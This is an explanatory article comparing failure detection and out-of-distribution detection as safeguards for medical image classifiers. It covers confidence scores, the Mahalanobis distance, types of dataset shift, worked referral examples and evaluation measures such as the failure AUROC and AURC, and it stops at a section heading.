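# Failure detection versus distribution-shift detection as goals for medical imaging safeguards

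## What do the two kinds of safeguard look for?

Hospitals use machine-learning models to read medical images, for example to find signs of pneumonia on a chest X-ray or outline a tumour on a brain scan. Every model makes mistakes, even on images similar to its training images. A safeguard is software that runs beside the model and flags cases a person should check before anyone acts on the output.

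Safeguards have one of two goals. *Failure detection* means ranking or flagging a model's predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means flagging single images that appear to come from outside the training distribution, which is the range of patients, scanners and diseases in the images used to train the model. Developers usually give the same reason for both, to keep wrong predictions away from patients, but the goals only partly overlap.

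### From an X-ray to a referral

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) uses a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, in which a classifier has to find opacities that look like pneumonia. The classifier receives each X-ray as a 224-by-224 grid of brightness values. Successive layers of a neural network turn the grid into a long list of numbers, the image's internal features. The features have no names, but X-rays with similar features tend to get similar predictions.

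The network uses the features to compute one score per class, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.6. The powers are about 7.4 and 1.8, so the probability of pneumonia is 7.4 / 9.2, or about 0.80, and the network predicts pneumonia.

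Besides making a prediction, a system with a safeguard computes a confidence score and compares it with a threshold. The score can be any number whose low values are a warning not to trust the prediction. Under the rule given in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), the system outputs the prediction for image *x* if the confidence score *g*(*x*) is at least the threshold τ, and otherwise filters it out. In a clinic, filtering out means referring the case to a radiologist. The rule doesn't specify how to compute *g*, so either a failure detector or an OOD detector can supply it.

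Raising the confidence threshold sends more cases to the radiologist. A wrong prediction that still scores above it is a silent failure. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) describes these as cases where both the classifier and the confidence score fail.

### The failure label and the outlier label

To test a safeguard, researchers use one of two labels to mark which images it should have flagged. The failure label is 1 if the model's prediction for an image is wrong and 0 if it is right. The outlier label is 1 if the image comes from a source the researchers define as outside the training distribution and 0 otherwise, whatever the model predicts.

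The failure label requires the true diagnosis, which is expensive to obtain. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two chest X-ray classifiers on images from outside the training hospital, using the consensus of three or five radiologists as the diagnosis for each image. The label is also specific to one model, because a retrained classifier will make some of its errors on different patients.

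Labelling an image as an outlier requires knowing only where it came from. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a typical small test with 50 brain MRI images and 50 outliers, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. Building the test required no diagnoses. The framework sorted 99% of the images correctly, but the set contained no brain CT images or damaged MRI slices, which would have been harder to sort.

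Outlier labels are easy to assign, but they depend on how a study defines an outlier. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) counts a change of protocol or image quality among the shifts that an OOD detector should flag. *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection of 14 medical datasets for testing OOD detectors, has a category for "covariate-shifted in-distribution" images, where the appearance has changed but the images still count as familiar. A chest X-ray from a hospital with a different imaging protocol could therefore be labelled an outlier in one study but not in another.

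Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images arrive without true annotations after a model is deployed, which makes its performance difficult or impossible to assess. According to Chapagai and colleagues, a clinic needs "a signal, available without labels, that a particular prediction is probably wrong".

### A score from the output: the softmax baseline

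The simplest candidate for that signal is the probability that the classifier already gives to its own prediction, which is 0.80 in the pneumonia example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this number as a standard of comparison, now called the softmax baseline. They tested it on both problems, using images, text and speech. Correct predictions tended to have higher probabilities than both wrong predictions and predictions for examples from datasets the classifier wasn't trained on.

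They also warned against taking the number literally. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. On real digits that the classifier got wrong, it was 86%. The useful information is in the order of the scores. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which a second model replaces every confidence *p* with 0.9 + 0.1*p*. The X-ray with 0.80 now has 0.98, which is badly overconfident. But the ranking is unchanged, so a clinic that moves its threshold from 0.75 to 0.975 refers the same patients.

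Many chest X-ray models give a separate yes or no for each of a dozen or so findings, because one patient can have several. For these models, Chapagai and colleagues use the margin, which is the distance between a finding's score and the cut-off at which the model reports it. Again, a finding that scores just above the cut-off deserves less trust than one that scores far above it.

### A score from the features: the Mahalanobis distance

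Output-based confidence is known to miss some errors. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Its developers used an image generator to make a chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest, and the model mistook the apple for a prosthesis. The report concludes that a model can be confidently wrong when a strange object resembles something it has learned. The developers' system rejects inputs that it identifies as out-of-distribution.

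Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, offered a way to measure strangeness directly. Softmax probabilities depend on which side of the boundary between classes an image falls and how far from it. An image can lie a long way out on the pneumonia side, and so get a high probability, while being nowhere near any pneumonia case in the training set. Their method measures the distance to the training cases instead:

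1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. For each class *c*, compute the average feature vector μ_c. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how widely the features spread around those averages and how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features *z*, compute the squared distance (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c) to each class and keep the smallest.
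4. Put a minus sign in front, so that a far-off image has low confidence, and compare the result with a threshold.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes this a Mahalanobis distance rather than an ordinary one. For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5 across the training images. A new image that differs from the class average by 5 on only the second feature is at an unremarkable distance of 1, while the same difference on only the first feature gives a distance of 5.

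Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, applied the method to chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to recognise pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on patients without pacemakers, catheters or other devices, then tested it on patients with pacemakers. They labelled every pacemaker image an outlier, whether or not the classifier got the effusion right. With features from the last hidden layer, the usual choice, a pacemaker image had a larger distance than a familiar image in only 57% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. At the best layer, the figure was 75%. The best layer was different when the training set contained only men and the unfamiliar images were X-rays of women, so nobody can pick it in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

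### Ways in which images can change

The pacemaker is one of many things that can make incoming images differ from the training set. Castro and colleagues classify these differences by where they arise in the process that produces an image. A disease alters the patient's anatomy, and a scanner turns that anatomy into an image. Either step can change, and so can how often the disease occurs.

*Corruption shift* is damage to the image itself, such as blur caused by the patient moving. *Acquisition shift* is a change of scanner, protocol or site that leaves the disease categories unchanged. In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, researchers train a tumour-outlining model on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, and a clinic then uses it on scans from a conventional 1.5-tesla machine.

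*Manifestation shift* occurs when disease variants that were absent from the training data appear within known categories. Bungert and colleagues created such a shift for a classifier that separates benign from malignant skin lesions. They left certain subtypes out of training, including actinic keratosis, which they counted as malignant, and tested the classifier on those. The classifier could still label these lesions correctly, because each one was either benign or malignant.

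Under *new-class shift*, the model cannot predict correctly because the image's true category is not among its possible outputs. For example, a classifier that can only choose between lung opacity and pleural effusion will always mislabel an X-ray whose sole finding is a collapsed lung. Jaeger and colleagues also include images from an entirely different task in this category. *FRODO* (2019) deals with a practical case, using the Mahalanobis distance to keep side views and images of other body parts away from a model for frontal chest X-rays.

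*Prevalence shift* changes only how common each disease is. Pneumonia might appear in a tenth of X-rays in summer and a quarter in winter, while each X-ray still looks like those in the training set.

Names for the types of shift vary between papers. Jaeger and colleagues group corruption, acquisition and manifestation shift under "covariate shift", while *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for both new scanners and changes in how a disease looks.

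Prevalence shift also shows why some safeguards work on batches. No single winter X-ray is unusual, so only a comparison of many images with a reference set can reveal the change. This is *dataset-shift detection*, or drift detection. Its alarm applies to the whole stream of images, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide which of today's films to read again. The alarm also does not always reveal the cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a new scanner can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease, but the remedies differ. Recalibrating the outputs can correct for a change in prevalence, but only if nothing else has changed.

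### When the output is an outline

Many medical models do segmentation, which means they classify each pixel by whether it belongs to an organ or a lesion. The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels as tumour, the model marks 80, and 72 pixels are in both outlines, the Dice score is 144 / 180, or 0.8. The score ranges from 0 for outlines that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones.

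Failure in segmentation is a matter of degree, so researchers must either choose a Dice score below which an outline counts as failed or work with the score itself. A confidence score for segmentation can start from the uncertainty of each pixel or from the image as a whole. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that most earlier work concentrated on one approach and neglected ways of combining pixel uncertainties into a single number per image. The two goals also remain distinct for outlines. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) reports both a Dice score, which requires an expert's outline, and a Mahalanobis distance, which does not, for its scans.

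### Four research traditions with one stated aim

Jaeger and colleagues found four lines of research meant to make classifiers safe to deploy using confidence scores. Each has its own standard test.

| Tradition | What a good score should do | Usual test images |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Rank correct predictions above wrong ones | Images like the training data |
| Selective classification | Keep errors rare among the predictions that the system accepts | Images like the training data |
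| Uncertainty estimation | Give probabilities that express how far to trust a prediction | Images like the training data, occasionally corrupted ones |
| OOD detection | Separate familiar images from outliers | Familiar images mixed with new-class images |

Selective classification is the oldest of these. Jaeger and colleagues trace the idea of a classifier that may abstain to 1957 work on character recognition. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" is much more recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it to Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper covered both errors and outliers. Later work mostly addressed only one of the two.

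Uncertainty estimation does not fit clearly into either category. Hong and colleagues observe that uncertainty can be high because an image is unfamiliar or because a familiar image is hard, for instance when two diseases look alike. Uncertainty also has no true value to check an estimate against, so researchers judge estimates by how well they serve some other task, often out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

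Bernhardt and colleagues expect most images in most deployments to resemble the training data, yet they found that the literature on confidence scores had concentrated on unfamiliar inputs, dataset shift and calibration (whether a stated 80% is right 80% of the time). Some recent work addresses both failure detection and shift detection. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats failure prediction and OOD detection as complementary parts of reliability. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) tests a pneumonia classifier on familiar X-rays and on an outside set. The triage system in *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimates both the confidence of each prediction and how well the image fits the training distribution before it issues a decision or defers to a person.

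If the goal is for fewer wrong predictions to reach patients, how much does a safeguard that flags unfamiliar images help? When does a hospital need one that flags doubtful predictions instead, or both?

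## Why can an unfamiliar image be read correctly and a familiar one wrongly?

A classifier can read an image correctly if the signs it relies on are present and mean the same as they did in training. A new scanner may change the contrast or grain of an image without altering those signs. A familiar scanner can also produce X-rays on which a faint opacity could be pneumonia or an old scar, and the classifier will get some of these wrong no matter how many similar ones it was trained on.

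Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans at one hospital. Of these, 800 come from the scanner that supplied the training images, and the model misreads 64 of them. The other 200 come from a new scanner, and the model misreads 30 of them. The hospital has a perfect OOD detector, which flags every scan from the new scanner and no others, and a perfect failure detector, which flags every misread scan and no others.

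| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanner | 736 scans; neither safeguard flags them | 64 scans; only the failure detector flags them |
| New scanner | 170 scans; only the OOD detector flags them | 30 scans; both safeguards flag them |

The OOD detector refers 200 scans to a radiologist and catches 30 of the 94 errors. The other 170 referred scans had already been read correctly. The 800 accepted scans still contain 64 errors, so the error rate falls only from 9.4% across all scans to 8.0% among those accepted. The failure detector refers 94 scans and leaves no errors.

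Referring 200 scans at random would catch about 19 errors and leave the error rate of the accepted scans at about 9.4%. The OOD detector does better, catching 30 errors, but better engineering cannot raise that number because the detector is already perfect at its own task. No real failure detector is perfect, so the example compares the two goals and does not show which available product works better.

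The result also depends on how many of the new images the model misreads. If it misread all 200 scans from the new machine, the OOD detector would catch 200 of the 264 errors, miss the other 64, and waste none of the radiologist's time.

### The case for making errors the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this argument for runtime monitors, which are programs that reject unsafe outputs of a neural network in, say, a drone or a surgical robot. They write *f*(*x*) for the network's answer to an input *x* and Ω(*x*) for the true answer. The network's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

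D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor outputs 0 for every input that the network *f* gets right and 1 for every other input. Guérin and his co-authors call this task *out-of-model-scope detection*. It is the same as failure detection, whatever the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor outputs 0 for every input from the training distribution and 1 for every other input. This definition doesn't depend on *f*, so retraining the model changes the ideal failure detector but not the ideal OOD detector.

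The scope and the training distribution differ in two regions, the off-diagonal cells of the table. One contains unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right. Rejecting them makes the system less available, which in engineering means that it delivers correct service less often. The other contains familiar inputs that the network gets wrong, and accepting them makes the system less safe.

When the unfamiliar images all belong to classes absent from the training data, the network misreads every one of them, so an OOD detector that rejects them never discards a correct answer. The network can still misread familiar images, and the detector isn't designed to catch those errors.

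To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor by using the outlier labels as its output. They paired each of three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers, with nine sets of outliers. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are alterations designed to make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios.

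Even when the outliers came from new classes, the perfect monitor caught a median of less than 93% of errors. When the outliers were altered images or attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% figure probably overstates the share of errors an OOD detector would catch in clinical use, because it depends on how many outliers the test contains. With equal numbers of familiar and new-class images and an error rate of 8% on the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of every 108 errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, there are about eight errors on familiar images for each error on a new-class image, and the same detector catches 11% of all errors.

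The experiments also compared six real monitors, including the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis distance, and their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or outliers. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of outliers. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reports a similar reversal on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The softmax baseline did worse than another method, GradNorm, when the goal was to accept every familiar image, but better when the goal was to accept only the familiar images that were correctly classified.

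The choice of goal also affects how to build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat those 127 as normal, since they come from the training distribution, but a failure detector should not. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose only slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set a monitor's threshold, adopts the same goal of rejecting wrong predictions whether or not the image is familiar.

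### Where does the training distribution end?

Guérin and his co-authors also object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened test photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and finally 38%. After the first step the images look different, but the network still classifies most of them correctly. The researcher has to choose where along this scale "familiar" images become "unfamiliar". At the brightest step even the true label is in doubt, because a washed-out photograph of a dog may no longer show a dog.

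People can't reliably identify outliers for a network, because images that look odd to a person may not be the ones the network has difficulty reading. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to belong to the training distribution.

The field's usual definition leaves this open. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines an outlier as a sample from a different distribution and lets each application specify what "distribution" means. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise defining the term by a difference in distribution and distinguish four meanings of it. They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on unfamiliar data in general.

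In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some classes treated as new were near-duplicates of familiar ones. For example, a test might treat "African elephant" as familiar and "African bush elephant" as new. The researchers compare the problem to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed. They propose measuring how far an image has shifted instead of giving it a yes-or-no label.

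One method splits an image's features into content and style, and measures the distance to the nearest familiar image for each. On a large photograph collection, most detectors' AUROC (the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as stranger than a random familiar image) rose by nearly 40% from the smallest change in content to the largest. Changes in style had much less effect. A published score for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector therefore depends heavily on how far its outliers were from the familiar images.

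### Can the detectors recognise unfamiliar images at all?

A hospital may still want to know whether an image comes from another distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot answer that question, whichever score one computes from it.

Feature-based detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. But training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its own classes. In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy without having to distinguish cats from dogs. When the network was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC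 of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

They then estimated how much of this error cannot be removed. Using features from networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a simple linear classifier on labeled examples of both familiar images and outliers, which a real detector never has. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the harder outliers from the familiar images.

Li and colleagues treat the shortfall as irreducible error. It fell only slowly as models grew larger, and was still over 5% for the largest one they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" may be slightly too strong, since a linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space and a curved one might do better. Even so, no detector can extract information that the features do not contain.

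Sometimes some of the features do capture the difference, but hundreds of others are irrelevant. The researchers looked for the combinations of features that best revealed a given set of outliers and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But combinations that helped with one set of outliers made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which outliers to expect. Anthony and Kamnitsas found the same problem in chest X-rays, where the best layer for detecting pacemakers was not the best for detecting a change in the patients' sex.

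Logit-based detectors, of which the softmax baseline is the best known, use the class scores, or logits, from which softmax computes its probabilities. A low top probability means that the classifier is unsure which class to choose, which can happen even with a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, any of which would be a reasonable label. When the researchers compared only these photographs with outliers, AUROC was around 0.6.

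An outlier can also land deep inside a known class and get a confident answer. Every logit-based method the researchers tried performed about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of outliers also passed, on average, across 14 models and several sets of outliers.

### Why the usual repairs fall short

Researchers have proposed many fixes, and Li and colleagues tested the popular ones. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some models on one set of outliers but gave no clear advantage on two others. If the outliers and the familiar images have the same features, both scores fail.

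Another approach is to include outliers in the training data. One version, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them. This improved detection on most of the new-class tests, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. In a hospital, that would mean better detection of foreign objects but more misread scans from a new machine.

A related version adds an explicit "anything else" class. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

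Some methods try to isolate the uncertainty that comes from too little training data. This uncertainty should grow as images get further from the training set, but it also shrinks as the training set grows, even for images that are still outliers. In a test with three classes, this kind of detector got worse as the researchers added familiar data.

Generative models learn how probable each image is under the training distribution, written *p*(*x*), but an outlier can also have a high *p*(*x*). Suppose one feature varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in the training images, and a faulty scanner gives every image a value very close to 0. The faulty images then fall where *p*(*x*) is highest. Identifying them depends on how probable each image is under the outlier distribution compared with the training distribution, or *p*(*x* | outlier) / *p*(*x*), and *p*(*x*) alone does not determine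 that ratio. Li and colleagues found a case where OOD detection improved steadily as they made the model of the training data worse.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) takes up this argument and finds a similar gap with different data. In 19 test settings, a classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them from familiar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap.

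Some poor results, however, come from mistakes in preparing the data. On a set of scanned documents, one detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the training data still included the outlier class. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the models, the score rose to 0.911. This kind of leak does not explain away the results of Li and colleagues, though. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and outlier datasets for the same leak and found no evidence that the usual way of pairing datasets introduces it.

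### Two criticisms that need different answers

Guérin and his co-authors criticise the goal of OOD detection. They show that errors would get through even if the hospital had a flawless OOD detector, as the 64 familiar errors do in the invented example. Li and colleagues criticise the tools, arguing that detectors built from an ordinary classifier cannot be relied on to recognise outliers. A breakthrough in OOD detection would answer Li's criticism but not Guérin's.

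A method that scores badly at finding outliers may also still be good at finding errors. For example, a low softmax probability on one of the ImageNet photographs with several objects counts against the method in an OOD test, because the photograph is familiar. The same behaviour might be useful in a clinic, since a radiologist should probably look at an image with two plausible readings.

Making failure detection the goal still leaves some errors undetected, though. If a network confidently classifies a dog as a cat because it has no features to tell them apart, a failure detector that uses the same features or logits will miss the error too. In such cases, the evidence from Li and colleagues counts against both kinds of safeguard, and a hospital needs information from outside the classifier to catch the image.

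### Defining "out of distribution" relative to a model

Several researchers have tried to keep the term "out-of-distribution" but define it relative to the model in use. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) label an image +1 if the deployed classifier gets it right and −1 if it gets it wrong, whatever the cause. They aim to accept the first group and reject the second. This is essentially failure detection on a test set that deliberately includes new classes and changes of style.

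Their results show why a fixed outlier label suits some models poorly. They compared a standard ResNet50 with a version trained using CLIP, a method that learns from a very diverse collection of images and captions. On ImageNet-R, which contains familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, the standard version classified 36% of the images correctly and the CLIP version 61%. Rejecting the whole set would discard many correct answers, especially from the CLIP version, while accepting it would let through many errors from both.

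Averly and Chao also found that the more accurate a model was on restyled images, the easier it generally was to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The softmax baseline was usually best at this, and it was also better than the more elaborate methods at finding errors on familiar photographs. No method was clearly best for new classes.

In the master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer and imagines a landing system that sees a runway with an eagle in one corner of the image. No training image contained an eagle, yet the system should still estimate its own position correctly. Valentin proposes calling an input in-distribution if it has a true answer, models trained in slightly different ways give nearly the same answer, and their stated uncertainty is reliable.

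A clinic can check whether models agree without knowing the diagnosis, which makes this approach attractive. Its weakness, as Valentin acknowledges, is that similar models can agree on a wrong answer when an image is very different from their training data.

Guérin has since co-written a more conciliatory paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which treats three kinds of monitoring as complementary: OOD monitoring, out-of-model-scope monitoring, and checks on the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the designers meant the system to work. The paper's application is runway detection, but the scheme carries over to radiology. If a developer intends a model for adult chest X-rays, a child's X-ray violates the operating conditions, and software could detect this from the patient's age without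 analysing the image. An adult's X-ray from an unknown scanner meets the conditions but is out-of-distribution. If the model misreads an adult's X-ray from the usual scanner, the image meets the conditions and is in-distribution, so only a failure detector is designed to flag it.

Dario and colleagues call inputs outside the training distribution *threats*, meaning they may cause a failure but need not. This definition leaves a role for OOD detection without treating every unfamiliar image as an error.

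### When nobody outside the company knows the training data

Calling an image familiar or unfamiliar assumes that we know what the model was trained on, which is doubtful for CLIP. The images in ImageNet-R are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on a different and much larger collection, which OpenAI has not released and which may include many similar pictures.

*OODBench* (2026) describes the same problem for large vision-language models, which process images and text together. Researchers traditionally created outliers by choosing categories absent from the training set. When the training data cover a very wide range of subjects, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar "becomes ill-defined", and finding images beyond it is hard.

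A hospital that buys a model with undisclosed training data cannot assign an outlier label to X-rays from its newest scanner, because the developer may have trained on images from the same machine. It also cannot compute the Mahalanobis distance in the standard way, which requires the features of the training images. The hospital can still label failures, because this requires only the model's predictions and the true diagnoses.

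The hospital could build a substitute reference set from its own past images if the developer gives it access to the model's features. The distance would measure how unusual an image is for that hospital. An image could be unusual there but common in the training data, or the reverse. If the reference set contained only images that the model had read correctly, as Guérin and his co-authors recommend for training images, the detector would at least compare each new case with known successes.

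## What do separate evaluations hide, and what measure would replace them?

To compare two safeguards, a researcher needs test images, a label for each image and a number that sums up the result. Jaeger and colleagues examined how the four research traditions make these choices and found three pitfalls:

1. The traditions define the task differently, so nobody can compare their results.
2. Their test images leave out many of the ways in which a classifier fails in practice.
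3. OOD researchers usually state that they want to catch errors, but they test whether a method finds outliers.

### How a worse classifier can get a better score

Researchers in misclassification detection usually report the failure AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

Failure AUROC = P(g(correct) > g(wrong)) + ½ P(g(correct) = g(wrong))

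Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes. This is fine when all the methods being compared use the same classifier, but many methods change the classifier, for example by adding a term to its training objective. Such a method changes which predictions are wrong, so it partly determines the errors it is tested on detecting.

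Suppose a classifier reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, with a failure AUROC of 0.80. A developer retrains it with a new confidence method, and it misreads 50 more scans. It gives all 50 lower confidence than any correct prediction. When each of the 100 original errors is paired with each correct prediction, the error has lower confidence in 82% of pairs, up from 80%. The failure AUROC rises to (100 × 0.82 + 50 × 1.00) / 150 = 0.88. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%, but anyone who looked only at the failure AUROC would prefer the retrained system.

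Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier for apes and bears. Three methods give the same confidence score as each other on every image, but the one that makes the classifier less accurate gets the highest failure AUROC. Average precision with errors as the target, another common measure, has the same weakness and is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

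The researchers also found a published case involving ConfidNet, a small network trained on top of a finished classifier. ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which tends to be low when the prediction is wrong. Its inventors reported that it beat dropout averaging, a method that runs an image through the classifier many times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and uses the highest averaged class probability as the confidence score.

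On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ConfidNet again had the higher failure AUROC, 0.889 against 0.875 for averaging. But averaging also corrects some of the classifier's mistakes, and its accuracy was higher, 75.5% against 73.3%. A developer cannot tell from failure AUROC alone which system would let fewer errors through.

### Failures that the tests leave out

Three of the traditions use familiar images, and OOD researchers use new classes. New scanners, new hospitals, motion blur and unseen variants of known diseases fall between the two.

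Jaeger and colleagues object to the term "near-OOD" for new classes that resemble familiar ones. A pneumonia X-ray from another hospital is even closer to the training data, but the usual OOD test omits it. They also point out that robustness researchers, who study how accurate classifiers remain when images change, had built many benchmarks with realistic changes, while no equivalent benchmarks existed for confidence scores.

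*OpenMIBOOD* fills part of this gap for medical images. Its familiar images include frames from gallbladder surgery and MRI scans of the brain. It compares these with other images, including frames clouded by surgical smoke, MRI scans from a different machine and CT scans of the same group of people.

### Testing for errors with an outlier label

*OpenMIBOOD* lists preventing silent failures and referring unreliable predictions to people among its aims. But its main measure is the AUROC for telling outliers from familiar images (the outlier AUROC), which does not depend on whether the classifier was right.

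For some of the outlier images, the researchers could have checked whether the classifier's predictions were wrong. The brain classifier separates people with normal cognition from people with Alzheimer's disease, and both diagnoses still apply to the CT scans, but the researchers label those scans outliers because they expect unreliable predictions. They may well be right, since brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, but the outlier AUROC does not test that expectation.

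They argue that recognising such changes may be more useful than trying to improve the model, because medical training data are scarce and a model may never learn to read images from a new machine. They therefore want researchers to analyse detection and generalisation separately. This is a fair defence of OOD detection as a separate task, but a high score on that task is not evidence that a method catches errors.

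A small example shows how far failure detection and shift detection can diverge. A test contains 100 familiar X-rays, eight of which the classifier misreads, and 100 X-rays of diseases that are not among the classifier's classes. Detector P assigns every familiar X-ray higher confidence than every new-class X-ray, and assigns the highest confidence to the eight misread X-rays. Detector Q ranks the 92 correctly read X-rays highest, followed by the new-class X-rays and then the eight misread ones.

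| | Outlier AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Detector Q | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A clinic using detector Q could refer every wrong prediction and no correct ones. But when scored on the outlier label, Q loses one percentage point for each familiar error to which it assigns lower confidence than the new-class X-rays. Detector P gets a perfect score on that label, even though the eight readings it is most confident about are wrong.

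### One number for accuracy and ranking

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a single measure that works for any confidence score, uses the failure label and accounts for the classifier's accuracy. They found one in selective classification, where few people used it as the main result.

Let e_i be the failure label of case *i*, g_i its confidence score and *N* the number of cases. The symbol 𝟙[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. At a threshold τ, the share of cases that the system accepts and the error rate among them are:

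Coverage(τ) = (1/N) Σ 𝟙[g_i ≥ τ]

Selective risk(τ) = Σ e_i 𝟙[g_i ≥ τ] / Σ 𝟙[g_i ≥ τ]

Lowering the threshold admits cases one at a time, starting with the most confident. If R_k is the error rate among the *k* most confident cases, the area under the risk-coverage curve is their average:

AURC = (1/N) (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)

Here is the calculation for five cases, of which the second and fifth most confident are wrong:

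| Cases accepted | Prediction just added | Error rate among accepted cases | Accepted errors as a share of all five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Right | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Right | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The AURC is the average of the third column, about 0.30, and lower is better. It improves when the classifier makes fewer errors or when the confidence score moves the errors down the list.

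In the CIFAR-100 comparison, dropout averaging had a better AURC than ConfidNet (0.0670 versus 0.0727, where lower is better), which reverses their order by failure AUROC. Averaging was also better on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, but only slightly (0.0052 versus 0.0053).

### Why AURC gives confident errors too much weight

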